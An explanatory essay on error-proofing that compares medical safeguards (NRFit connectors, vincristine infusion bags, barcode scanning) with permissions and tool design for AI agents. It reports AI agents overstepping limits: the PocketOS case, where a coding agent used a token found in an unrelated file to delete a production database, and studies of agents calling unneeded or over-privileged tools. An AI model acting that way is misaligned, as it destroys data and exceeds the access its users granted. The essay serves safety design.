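An AI agent also chooses from a menu, and it picks a tool almost entirely by its name and description, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide recommends descriptions that say when to use a tool and what it does not do. For example, "Search files by content" is better than "Search files".

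Anthropic gives similar advice for names. If an agent can search two services, `asana_search` and `jira_search` are easier to tell apart than two tools with vague or overlapping names. A parameter called `user_id` is clearer than one called `user`. Anthropic also found that Claude retrieved information more precisely when tools returned readable names instead of long random identifiers. Some models work better with the service's name at the start of a tool's name and others with it at the end, so developers have to test their own choice.

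The aim is the same as that of tall-man lettering, but the mechanism is different. A language model receives text as tokens, numbered fragments of words, so capital letters are no larger in its input. Writing `DELETE_file` may well change the model's behaviour, but experiments on human eyesight are not evidence that it will.

### Hints for software

Some labels are for the harness to act on. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers the tools, and a host, meaning the application that the user works in, runs the model and forwards its calls. Since March 2025 a server has been able to attach four hints to each tool:

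| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads data | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside systems, for example by sending email | True |

A host that follows the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. It can let read-only calls through and pause destructive ones until the user approves, in which case the label triggers a forcing function for the agent.

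But the standard does not require the host to pause. The project's blog states, "Every property is a hint" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hosts must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a server the host trusts. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that a hint protects the user only if it causes the host to prompt them. The server can try to ask the user itself, but only if the host cooperates, and the standard does not specify whether a server that cannot ask should proceed or refuse.

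Many of the labels also carry little information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined the hints on 98,291 tools from 4,838 public servers in July 2026. About 26% of the tools had no hints, and another 40% had one identical set of four hints. More than half of the tools were read-only but had `destructiveHint` filled in, although that hint does not apply to read-only tools. One large publisher accounted for much of this. The study did not call any of the tools, so it cannot show how many labels were false.

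Even an accurate hint describes a tool, not a particular call. `delete_file` has the same hint whether the agent is about to delete the March draft or the finished March report. A host that relies on the hint must interrupt the user for both or for neither.

### Written rules and probability

A written rule, such as "never delete anything without asking", makes a forbidden call less likely, but the harness will still run the call if the model writes it. An agent broke such rules when it deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS.

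Making an error less likely can still help a lot. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 tasks, and a written rule cuts this to once in 10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number of wrong deletions falls from ten to one, but the chance of at least one is still about 63% if the tasks are independent. A company with good backups might accept that risk, but a company whose agent can delete the only copy of its customer records should not.

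Experiments are needed to measure how much a rule lowers the probability. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of instruction on models that tended to do more than the user had asked. The harm in their tasks was reading someone's private records unnecessarily, not deleting anything. Models may well be warier of deleting files, so the exact rates should not be applied to deletion.

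The test covers eight kinds of service, including banking, health care and smart homes, with six tools for each. Someone who asks for their checking account balance needs only `get_checking_balance`. If the model also fetches the savings balance and recent transactions, those calls count as unneeded. Two annotators identified the smallest sufficient set of tools for each of 240 requests, and paraphrasing brought the total to 720, split equally among precise, moderate and vague wording. Zhang and colleagues ran every request three times under each instruction on seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families. Software compared the tools called with the tools needed, so no second model had to judge the results.

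With no special instruction, the models made 1.72 calls for each one needed. The figure ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3, which also missed a fifth of the needed calls, to 2.39 for its successor DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Making the models' output less random did not help. The instructions had very different effects:

| Instruction | What it told the model | Total calls per needed call | Needed calls made | Unneeded calls |
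|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Use the tools to help the user | 1.72 | 93% | Baseline |
| Permission list | Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 95% | Almost none |
| Minimization | Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% | About 60% fewer |
| Clarification | Ask one question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% | About 56% fewer |
| Explicit scope | Do only what the user explicitly asked for | 1.42 | 89% | About a third fewer |
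| Intent echo | State what the user is asking for, then do only that | 1.74 | 96% | Almost unchanged |

The last column subtracts the needed calls from the total, because otherwise an instruction that made a model skip necessary work would look better than it was. The test put Clarification at a disadvantage because no user was there to answer, so a model that sensibly asked a question was scored as having done nothing. Intent echo did not change the average but raised DeepSeek-v3's total from 1.18 calls to 1.65, so an instruction that is harmless for one model can lead another to make too many calls.

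The permission list did best by far, but it contained exactly the tools each request needed, so someone had already worked out which those were. When Zhang and colleagues added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. The list was also only text, and Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-v4-Pro occasionally read data through tools it excluded. A developer who knows which tools a task needs can have the harness withhold the rest, which prevents such calls entirely.

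Zhang and colleagues also tested an instruction, SelfAudit, that has the model list its planned calls, point to the words in the request that justify each one, and remove the others before acting. On moderate and vague requests, four of the models read 43% less unneeded private data with this instruction, while the share of needed calls fell from 94% to 89%. Most of the benefit came from the removal step. When the models only had to justify their calls, they read 9% more unneeded data than before. Asked about "the latest" on a user's social media, Kimi-K2.7-Code gave a justification for four of its five planned calls, including one to the account settings.

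### Why precise requests worked better than rules

The user's wording mattered more than anything else in the test. The models made almost no unneeded calls when requests were precise, but about 2.7 calls for each needed one when requests were vague. Part of that gap reflects the annotators' strict standard. For "Give me an update on my finances", they counted only the checking balance as needed, though many people would want more. But human raters who reviewed a sample of the unneeded calls judged 64% of those following vague requests to be unwanted and 16% to be wanted.

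Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of why wording matters so much. Let *p* be the probability that the request needs a certain tool, *a* the harm from calling the tool when it isn't needed, and *b* the harm from leaving it out when it is. The average harm is *pb* from leaving the tool out and (1 − *p*)*a* from calling it, so calling it is better whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If leaving out a needed tool seems four times as bad as calling an unneeded one, the threshold is 20%, and a language model that follows this reasoning will call many tools that it probably doesn't need. The researchers present this as a way to interpret the results, and have not shown that language models calculate anything of the kind.

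On this account, "access only the minimum data" raises the threshold. The agent makes fewer unneeded calls, but it also skips needed ones whose relevance is not obvious, as happened in the test. A precise request instead lowers *p* for the wrong tools without lowering it for the right one. Clear tool descriptions should work the same way. When Zhang and colleagues replaced tool names with codes such as `api_fn_001` but kept the descriptions, the number of calls hardly changed, so these models seem to have relied mostly on the descriptions.

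Labels therefore work best when an agent has to choose between two tools it may use and the wrong choice does little damage. If an agent can either search a contact list or download all of it, a good description will usually steer it to the search, and an occasional unnecessary download wastes only time. A hard limit would be worse, because some tasks need the whole list. Offering fewer tools also helps. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of related tools from 10 to 15 in a test of two models, total calls per needed call rose from 3.60 to 4.21.

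Labels can also help prevent errors that nobody has written a check for, such as deleting the April draft instead of the March one. A file listing that showed each draft's month and last editor would make that error less likely. The final report still needs a check in the harness because even one error there is unacceptable.

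## Connectors that do not fit, and permissions that do not reach

A Luer connector consists of a tapered cone and a matching socket. When the two are pushed together, friction holds them in place, as *Critical Study on the Tube-to-Chip Luer Slip Connectors* explains. Manufacturers long put this fitting on nearly every kind of syringe, needle and tubing, so staff could attach any syringe to any line. According to *Accidental epidural catheter removal rates and strength required for disconnection*, it was used on intravenous lines, feeding tubes, spinal needles and breathing equipment.

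The same convenience let staff make the wrong connection. *Nasogastric/nasoenteric tube-related adverse events* notes that a feeding set with a Luer fitting could connect to a vein. A syringe meant for a vein could also connect to a spinal needle. The wrong connection held as firmly as the right one, so nothing about the fit would alert a nurse to the mistake.

*Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia due to occlusion alarm misinterpretation* cites a review of 130 misconnections involving the spine or nerves, reported between 1999 and 2019. In 38 of them, an intravenous drug entered the epidural space, just outside the membrane around the spinal cord, and in 33 it entered the spinal fluid. In another 36, the error ran the other way, and a drug meant for the epidural space went into a vein. The review cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many misconnections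 went unreported or how many injections staff gave correctly in that period.

Patients, as well as staff, can make wrong connections. *Inadvertent Epidural and Intravenous Line Swap* describes a patient on an ordinary ward who swapped his own epidural and intravenous lines. The paper suggests better explanations and closer monitoring, but concedes that some patients will not understand the explanation. It says that the two lines would ideally have different fittings.

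### A different shape for each route

Clinicians had documented problems with Luer connections by 1968, according to *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that by 2002 a hospital in Adelaide was developing a color-coded spinal connector that did not fit Luer equipment. The international standard for spinal connectors, ISO 80369-6, did not appear until 2016.

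ISO 80369 is a family of standards in which each part specifies a connector for one kind of use. Feeding tubes use ENFit. Spinal, epidural and nerve-block equipment uses NRFit, and inflatable limb cuffs have their own connector. Intravenous lines keep the Luer shape. *Switchover to ISO 80369-6 (neuraxial applications) in Japan* (Omi, Ohmura and Miyasaka, 2024) reports that Japanese hospitals therefore adopted the intravenous standard almost without noticing, and that the disruption came from changing the connectors for other routes.

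NRFit looks much like Luer, but NursingCenter (2020) gives its diameter as 20% smaller. A Luer cone is therefore too wide for an NRFit socket, and an NRFit cone should be too loose in a Luer socket to seal. ECRI's *NRFit Neuraxial Connectors* (2020) describes NRFit as physically incompatible with other small connectors. This claim is supported more by geometry than by trials. The laboratory part of the epidural catheter study measured how much force pulls a connection apart, not whether mismatched connectors can be joined. That force still matters in practice because the correct tubing has to stay attached.

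Adoption is uneven. California required the new spinal connectors from January 2017, and suppliers are withdrawing the Luer versions from Australia and New Zealand, according to *Episode #241 The Impact of ISO 80369-6 Neuraxial Connectors*, a podcast from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. GEDSA's *Japan Health System Improves Patient Safety with Adoption of NRFit Neuraxial Connectors* (2021) announced that every hospital in Japan had switched. GEDSA is the suppliers' trade association and owns the NRFit trademark, so it has an interest in promoting adoption. Ireland's health service has issued a national alert on moving to NRFit. The ventilator study, from January 2025, describes medicine as still far from a consistent changeover. ISO published a second edition of the standard that May.

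Hospitals have had more trouble adopting ENFit, the new feeding connector. NursingCenter estimated in 2020 that about a quarter of US hospitals used it, and described full adoption as complicated and able to take several months. Japan began switching in 2019, but the new connector's smaller diameter caused several practical problems. Omi and colleagues report that in May 2022 the country had to allow the old feeding connectors alongside the new ones. It had finished changing its spinal connectors the year before. A shape that prevents wrong connections can also make the correct connection work less well, and hospitals discover this only when they use the connector.

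### Adapters, mixed stock and wrong drugs

During a changeover, a hospital may have new feeding tubes and old syringes. Someone can join them with an adapter, a short piece with a different fitting at each end. A Luer syringe then fits the feeding tube again, so any intravenous drug in the syringe could be injected into the tube. If the adapter stays on after the one feed that needed it, the next nurse faces the same hazard, possibly without knowing it.

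Old stock has a similar effect. A doctor who opens a spinal needle with a Luer socket has none of the new protection, even if the hospital has officially switched. The two kinds of syringe are also easy to confuse in a drawer. ASRA's *What Is ISO 80369-6:2016?* (2018), from an American society of anesthesiologists, notes that manufacturers choose the color and packaging, though some seem likely to use yellow, which often marks spinal equipment. The Irish alert, HSE's *Implementation of NRFit*, lists the cost and complexity of managing two connector systems among the risks of not changing.

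Even a complete changeover leaves errors that no connector can prevent. *Inadvertent Intrathecal Administration of Digoxin, with Review of the Literature* describes a young mother who died after staff injected digoxin, a heart drug, into her spinal fluid. Staff had meant to give a spinal injection and gave one with the wrong drug, so an NRFit syringe would have fitted. The literature contained six earlier cases. The paper's recommendations concern drugs with similar vials in the same workspace.

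At a hospital in The Hague in 2019, six patients received spinal injections from a batch of morphine syringes that the pharmacy had made up wrongly, according to *Serious Adverse Events after a Single Shot of Intrathecal Morphine*. The drug and the route were as intended, but the dose was far too high, and the label did not reveal the error.

The connector ensures only that the syringe and needle are meant for the same route, so someone still has to put the right drug into the right kind of syringe. If a nurse draws an intravenous drug into an NRFit syringe by mistake, the syringe will fit a spinal needle and allow the injection that the connector was designed to prevent.

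### Vincristine in a bag

Hospitals can use physical form in another way to prevent errors with vincristine, the cancer drug that some hospital software allows doctors to order only for intravenous use. Patients with leukemia may receive vincristine into a vein and a different drug into the spinal fluid during the same course of treatment. If both arrive in syringes, a doctor can pick up the wrong one. Vincristine injected into the spinal fluid kills over days or weeks, and nobody can reverse the injection. In December 2016, The ASCO Post's *NCCN Launches Campaign to Eradicate Fatal Vincristine Errors* counted 125 reported deaths since the 1960s. ISMP has since put the figure at more than 140, which may include older cases that came to light later.

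Regulators and hospitals tried warnings first. The FDA twice strengthened the wording on vincristine's label, and hospitals were supposed to put each syringe in an overwrap printed with a warning. Relias Media's *Joint Commission issues alert on vincristine administration* notes that a health worker could remove the overwrap before the syringe reached the doctor, and that spinal catheters could have fittings identical to intravenous ones.

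The better solution was for pharmacists to dilute vincristine in a small infusion bag instead of putting it in a syringe, as ISMP has urged since 2001. A doctor about to give a spinal injection expects a syringe holding a few milliliters. A bag needs a line and time to drip, and it holds more fluid than anyone would inject into a spine. To make the error, the doctor would have to pick up the bag by mistake and then set up an infusion into the patient's back without questioning it.

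An intravenous bag makes an accidental spinal injection very unlikely, but the error is still possible where spinal needles have Luer sockets, because the bag's tubing would fit them. An NRFit needle would block that connection. Robert Carlson, who led the campaign for bags at a network of American cancer centers, went slightly too far when he said that an intravenous bag cannot be used for a spinal injection.

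ISMP knows of no wrong-route case with vincristine in a bag. Rare use is unlikely to explain this. In a 2021 ISMP survey cited by The Joint Commission (2023), 94% of hospitals said they fully complied with the practice of dispensing vincristine in bags. Even if some overstated their compliance, a large share of doses must now go out in bags. Underreporting is also an unlikely explanation, because a patient's death from this error is hard to overlook. The evidence for bags is therefore stronger than the evidence for most medication safeguards.

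The labeling changed last. In January 2020 the FDA approved the removal of syringe instructions for Navelbine, a brand of the related drug vinorelbine. It did the same for vincristine on January 14, 2021, and FDA (2021) describes a similar change that the agency had requested for vinblastine. By April 2022 the labels for all drugs in this group included instructions to prepare them only in infusion bags.

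A label does not prevent a pharmacist from filling a syringe, so someone in the pharmacy must still choose the bag for each dose. Once they have, the bag protects the patient from a slip by anyone who handles the dose later. Using bags also requires nurses to change how they work. Nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital had always given drugs like vincristine by syringe through the side port of a running line, and CancerNetwork's *Mini-IV Drip Bag Delivery of Vincristine Avoids Risk of Deadly Errors* quotes a description of the switch as "a big change in practice".

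### Least privilege

The closest software equivalent of a connector that fits only one route is a credential that permits only one kind of action. Computer scientists call this principle least privilege. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines it as requiring a process to use only the authority needed for its current function. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle to a formal statement by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and related security designs to 1966.

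Organizations have known the principle of least privilege for half a century and mostly do not follow it. In one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. Another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store code, had more permissions than they needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), which cites both figures, attributes the excess to how rarely holders use the extra permissions, since nobody removes a permission that has never caused trouble.

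In 544 test scenarios that the same paper cites, six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models did this more often after a temporary failure. A refused request also looks like a failure, so restricting one tool may lead an agent to try a more powerful one if it is still available.

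Developers can instruct or train a model to prefer less powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested an instruction to do this and to retry at the same level before trying a stronger tool. It also proposes training models to treat the stronger tool as a last resort. Like written rules, both remedies leave the choice of tool to the model.

### Five ways to narrow an agent's reach

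Suppose a theater uses an agent to help run its ticket website. The site has a production environment, which customers use, and a staging environment, a copy where developers try out changes.

An agent that writes a weekly report on ticket sales needs to read the bookings but not change them, so the theater can give it a **read-only credential**. The database then refuses any command to delete last week's bookings, just as the file system could protect the final reports. Of the five limits, this one takes the least effort when it suits the task, but it rules out any task that requires changing the data.

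An agent that has to repair the booking page needs write access. A **token tied to one project or environment** lets it change staging but not production. The agent can still wreck staging, but the damage is confined to a copy the theater can do without, as long as staging and production don't share storage.

**Short-lived tokens** limit how long a credential works. Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases, says access tokens from one of its login systems expire after an hour. A copy forgotten in an old file is therefore harmless by the next day. But an agent can easily delete something within an hour, and an application can also request a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again. If a refresh token stays on disk, the short life of the access tokens gives much less protection.

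The theater can also give the agent **tools that omit dangerous functions**. Anthropic's guide to writing tools recommends a few tools for specific jobs rather than a wrapper for every function of an existing service. An agent that only changes the site's web address could have one tool, `set_domain`, with the credential kept in the harness where the model can't read it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further. It treats the tools visible to the model as the model's standing authority, and exposes risky ones only when the next step requires them. As before, a general tool for running commands would undo this protection if the agent could find a credential to use with it.

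A tool's arguments can be error-proofed too. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a software-repair agent that kept making mistakes with relative file paths after it had left the project's main folder. A relative path such as `reports/march_draft.docx` refers to a different file depending on which folder the agent is working in. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and refer to the same file from any folder. Anthropic reports that the model then used the tool "flawlessly", but gives no error counts.

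Anthropic offers this rule under the advice to "Poka-yoke your tools", and the term fits. The model no longer has to keep track of its current folder, so it cannot lose a file by getting that folder wrong. The tool can reject an incomplete path in one line of code, which makes the rule a forcing function for completeness. The rule does not ensure that the path leads to the right file, since the agent that deleted the finished March report used an absolute path.

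The most ambitious approach is to **derive permissions from the task**. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to resist attacks, but the method also applies to accidents. Before calling any tool, the model drafts lists of the websites, folders and commands that the user's request requires. The user edits and confirms the lists. Ordinary code then checks every call, blocking what the rules forbid, running what they permit, and holding anything else until the user decides. If the user does not answer in time, the call fails.

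In their example, a user asks the agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in `~/reports/`. The resulting rules let the agent fetch pages from that blog and write in that folder, but forbid it to run system commands. A few fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords and keys, apply to every task and override the task's own rules.

Drafting the rules first helps prevent accidents. An agent that hits an error partway through a task may decide that deleting something is a reasonable fix, but that error can't influence rules already drafted from the request alone. The rules can still be too loose. In the blog example, they let the agent write anywhere in `~/reports/`, so it could overwrite a finished report if it gets the file name wrong.

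Researchers also disagree about who should draft the rules. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* holds that the scoping decision must be made outside the agent. ClawGuard instead has the agent's own model draft the rules and relies on the user to correct them, so it depends on the user's attention like any other approval step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging such systems by what they prevent and also by how often they refuse legitimate actions, how much they burden users and how much delay they add. Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard way to do this.

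### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental firms for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database.

Jer Crane, the founder, writes in a long public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. The agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services. The agent used it to call Railway's API function `volumeDelete`, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

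Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars that the software had no record of. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own earlier behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, but the guess fits the rest of the record. One of the written rules the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code. A request to a hosting company is not a git command, so a model could have sent it without breaking that rule.

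Crane and Railway largely agree on what happened but not on which safeguards were missing. Crane writes that nothing in the process of creating the token warned that it could delete storage, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token "had we known". Crane also asserts that Railway did not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited power. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* repeats Crane's account of the missing warning.

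Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the token had access to the whole account, the widest access Railway offers. Narrower token types existed, but "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

The two accounts of whether anyone warned PocketOS are compatible, and Railway largely concedes the point. Railway's developer documentation did state that deleting a volume was permanent, but it said so in a description of the function, on a page that someone creating a token for domains had no reason to open. Three months before the deletion, Railway (2026) had described users creating tokens by hand and having to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

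### Which scope would have stopped the call

Both sides are partly right about the types of token. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's shared area) and for a single environment in one project, so Crane was wrong that no token could be tied to an environment. But Crane was right that no token can be limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains, because the types differ only in where a token works.

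The difference matters because the token had a legitimate use. A working business's custom domains presumably belong to its production services, so the token needed some access to production. The table compares the credentials Crane might have used.

| Credential | Could manage live domains | Could delete the production volume |
|---|---|---|
| Account token, as used | Yes | Yes |
| Workspace token | Yes | Yes |
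| Project token for production | Probably | Probably |
| Project token for staging | No | No, according to Railway's documentation |
| Token for domain changes only | Yes | No, but Railway lists no such token |

The entry for a production token rests on a customer's report, *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, in which 0xsikipon complains that these tokens can create, update and delete volumes but cannot rename them. If so, the narrowest token that could have done Crane's job would probably have allowed the deletion too. The right scope existed, as Abdelwahab put it, only if the job had been confined to staging.

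Limiting permissions by operation would have stopped the call without interfering with the work. Other hosts have such limits. The cloud company Akamai, for example, requires a token to have the `volumes:read_write` scope to delete a volume, as its *Delete a volume* shows. This limit is still fairly coarse, because the scope appears from its name to cover changing volumes as well as deleting them, so an agent with permission to enlarge a disk could probably also delete it.

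Railway's newer login system, which lets users grant an application limited access, would have helped only partly. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists roles such as viewer and member for the projects a user selects, but no role limited to domains. A viewer could not have deleted the volume, but presumably could not have changed a domain either.

Limits on the agent itself could also have prevented the deletion. PocketOS never gave the agent this token. The agent found it in a file unrelated to its task, and it could send requests to any address. A sandbox that hid the file or blocked the connection would have stopped the deletion even if the token had unlimited permissions. Rules derived from the task might also have stopped it, but if the user had confirmed Railway's address as a permitted destination, as a staging task on Railway could well require, only a rule about the request itself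 would have worked.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's own MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. According to the post, predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is true only when the agent goes through the server. The PocketOS agent used an ordinary command-line program to reach the API directly, and an agent with the same file and program could still do so. Railway has also added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which limits the harm from a wrong call but does not prevent the call.

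### Fixed shapes and chosen scopes

An NRFit needle's shape is fixed at the factory, so once a hospital buys the needles, every nurse who uses one gets the protection without having to decide anything. A token's scope, by contrast, is chosen by whoever creates the token. Railway's API enforced the scope of Crane's token exactly, but that scope was the entire account. Scoping a token is therefore closer to putting vincristine in a bag, a safeguard that depends on someone in the pharmacy remembering to use it each time.

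An overly broad scope is also hard to notice, because everything works until something uses the excess permissions. If the scope is too narrow, the first request fails and the token's owner finds out within minutes. Owners therefore get plenty of prompting to widen their tokens and almost none to narrow them. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* (jjao), a customer could not get a workspace token to work and learned from a reply that the task needed an account token. The customer who could not rename a volume could also have turned to a broader token. Like an adapter, a broad token solves a real problem quickly and is then left where someone else can find it.

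Railway's published instructions for AI agents now include "Choose the narrowest token that does the job". This is sound, but it is still only advice. California went beyond asking doctors to prefer NRFit needles, and suppliers in Australia are making the old ones hard to buy. A hosting company could likewise make the narrowest token the default and require extra steps to get an account-wide one. Users would then have more requests refused. To keep customers from going straight back to account-wide tokens, Railway would first have to offer a token for domains and let project tokens rename volumes.

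In other respects scopes can do more than shapes. A hospital that changes its connectors has to replace its stock and may spend months using both old and new ones, but a company can revoke a token and issue a narrower one in minutes. A scope can also expire, and it can permit reading but not deleting on the same piece of storage, while a connector fits the same kind of syringe whichever drug is in it.

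Scopes, like connectors, do not check what passes through a permitted route. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had two volumes attached to one database at the same location, and the conflict kept the database from starting. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer, antjanlaban, describes mistakenly deleting the one with the production data through the same `volumeDelete` function. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The job required permission to delete a volume in production, so a narrower token would not have helped. Only a check on which volume the request specified, the software equivalent of scanning the patient's wristband, could have caught the error.

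## Barcode scanning, and matching an action to its intended target

The Railway customer had permission to delete a volume and deleted the wrong one. Nurses can make the same kind of error, because a nurse who is allowed to give a drug to one patient on a ward is usually allowed to give it to the others. Barcode medication administration guards against this by checking the patient and the drug for each dose. *Scanning medication administration systems* (Raban, Gates and Westbrook, 2021) cites a 2014 survey in which almost 94% of 325 American hospitals used barcode administration.

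### From wristband to warning

Suppose a doctor has ordered a 5 mg tablet of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, for 8 a.m. The nurse brings a computer and a scanner to the bedside and scans the patient's wristband. The software finds the patient's record and the doses now due. The nurse then scans the tablet's package, and the software looks up the drug, strength and form and compares both scans with the order. If everything matches, the nurse gives the tablet and the software records the dose. If something does not match, the software shows a warning, which the nurse can often override.

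The comparison is a logical condition. Let *p* be the patient code on the wristband, *d* the drug on the package, *q* the amount in the packages scanned and *t* the current time. Systems differ in detail, but in essence the software accepts the dose if the record contains an active order *o* for which

patient(*o*) = *p* **and** drug(*o*) = *d* **and** dose(*o*) = *q* **and** |*t* − due(*o*)| ≤ *w*

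where *w* is the permitted gap between the scheduled and actual times, such as one hour. All four parts must hold for the same order. Otherwise the software could take the drug from one order and the dose from another, and accept a combination that no doctor had requested.

The condition covers the five rights unevenly:

| Right | What the software relies on | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
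| Patient | The code on the wristband | The patient is wearing someone else's wristband |
| Drug | The code on the package | The package has the right label and the wrong contents |
| Dose | The strength of the package and the number scanned | The nurse draws too much from the right vial |
| Route | At most the product's form, such as tablet or injection | The nurse injects the right drug into the wrong line |
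| Time | The computer's clock | The doctor scheduled the dose for the wrong hour |

Scanning can't catch a wrong order, because the software checks everything else against the order. If a doctor writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg, the scan will confirm the 10 mg dose. Scanning also can't catch mistakes the nurse makes afterward. Scanning a bag of heparin confirms the drug and its concentration, but a nurse who then types 80 into the pump instead of 8 will give it ten times too fast.

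Barcode scanning verifies a container's label but not its contents, a weakness listed in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025). The wrongly made morphine syringes in The Hague would therefore have passed a scan.

Scanning and connectors each catch some errors that the other misses. An NRFit syringe would have fitted the needle in the fatal digoxin injection, but scanning the vial would have shown that nobody had ordered digoxin for that patient. If a nurse scans the right intravenous drug and then tries to inject it into the epidural line, only the connector can stop the injection.

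### What happened to 14,041 doses

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and Yoon, 2010) reports the best-known test of barcode scanning. It took place on 35 wards of an American academic medical center that was introducing a new system. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses, some on wards with the system and some on wards still without it. Two clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed the patient.

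Poon and colleagues counted timing errors separately from all others. Non-timing errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, affected 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it, a relative fall of 41%. The share of doses with a potentially harmful non-timing error fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Timing errors fell by 27%, but potential harm from them did not change significantly. The researchers also reviewed 3,082 transcriptions of doctors' orders and found errors in 6.1% of those from wards without the system and in none from wards with it.

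Copying errors fell to zero because of the electronic medication record that the hospital introduced together with barcodes, not because of scanning. The record receives the doctor's order directly, so nobody on those wards copied orders any more. The most complete success in the study came from removing this step, while the step that the hospital kept and checked still went wrong in about one dose in 15.

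The electronic record probably also accounts for some of the fall in non-timing errors. It can keep nurses from forgetting a dose by showing them which ones are due, whereas a scanner cannot react to a dose that nobody tries to give. Raban and colleagues describe a study in a neonatal intensive care unit where preventable harm from drugs fell from 0.86 to 0.43 per 1,000 doses after the unit introduced both technologies. Most of the improvement came from fewer omitted doses.

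The design also leaves room for other explanations, because the hospital did not assign wards to the system at random and observers could presumably see which wards had scanners. Neither problem seems likely to account for a 41% fall by itself. The result is good evidence that the whole system works, but it does not measure how much of the benefit a hospital would get from buying only the scanners.

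### Later reviews and the evidence from Britain

Of the 11 studies that Raban and colleagues reviewed, only three tested scanning without a new electronic record. One of these, *Effect of barcode technology on medication preparation safety* (Küng, Aeschbacher and Rütsche, 2021), found that nurses in Switzerland made fewer wrong-drug and wrong-dose errors while preparing medicines with scanning, as one would expect if scanning the package prevents these errors. The nurses also prepared each dose in 15 seconds instead of 24, although an American intensive care unit recorded longer medication rounds after it introduced scanning.

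Mahmoud and colleagues' 2025 protocol for a British evaluation summarizes four systematic reviews published between 2010 and 2021. Together, the reviews suggest that scanning may reduce errors of patient, drug, dose and route but has little effect on timing. The 2010 review, *Bar code technology and medication administration error*, found no consistent fall in overall error rates, though scanning revealed kinds of error that hospitals had not detected before. But *The effects of bar-coding technology on medication errors* (Hutton, Ding and Wellman, 2021) found reductions in every study it included. The 2012 review, *Effects of bar code-assisted medication administration (BCMA) on frequency, type and severity*, found fewer errors in most studies but limited benefit to patients, and the studies often did not assess long-term effects.

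Better detection can explain part of the disagreement. In the neonatal unit, recorded errors rose even as harm fell, probably because the new record made late doses easier to notice. Local practice matters too. In one American hospital that Raban and colleagues describe, non-timing errors fell by 54% on one ward but did not change significantly on another with the same system. The researchers attributed this to differences in how the two wards gave medicines. Nobody has run a randomized trial.

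Most of the studies are American, and the results may not carry over to countries that package drugs differently. American hospitals mostly use single-dose packages. British wards keep many drugs in the manufacturer's original box, and patients often bring their own medicines from home. A code on a box of 28 tablets identifies the drug but not how many tablets the nurse takes out, so the software relies on the nurse for that number, *q*.

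Some packages have no usable code. In a 2026 survey by GS1 UK, which provides barcodes and so has an interest in the result, 64% of respondents had received medicines without barcodes in the previous month. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Barcode issues disrupting pharmacy work at more than half of NHS trusts* (2026) reports that missing or faulty codes moderately to severely disrupted pharmacy work at 57% of NHS hospital trusts.

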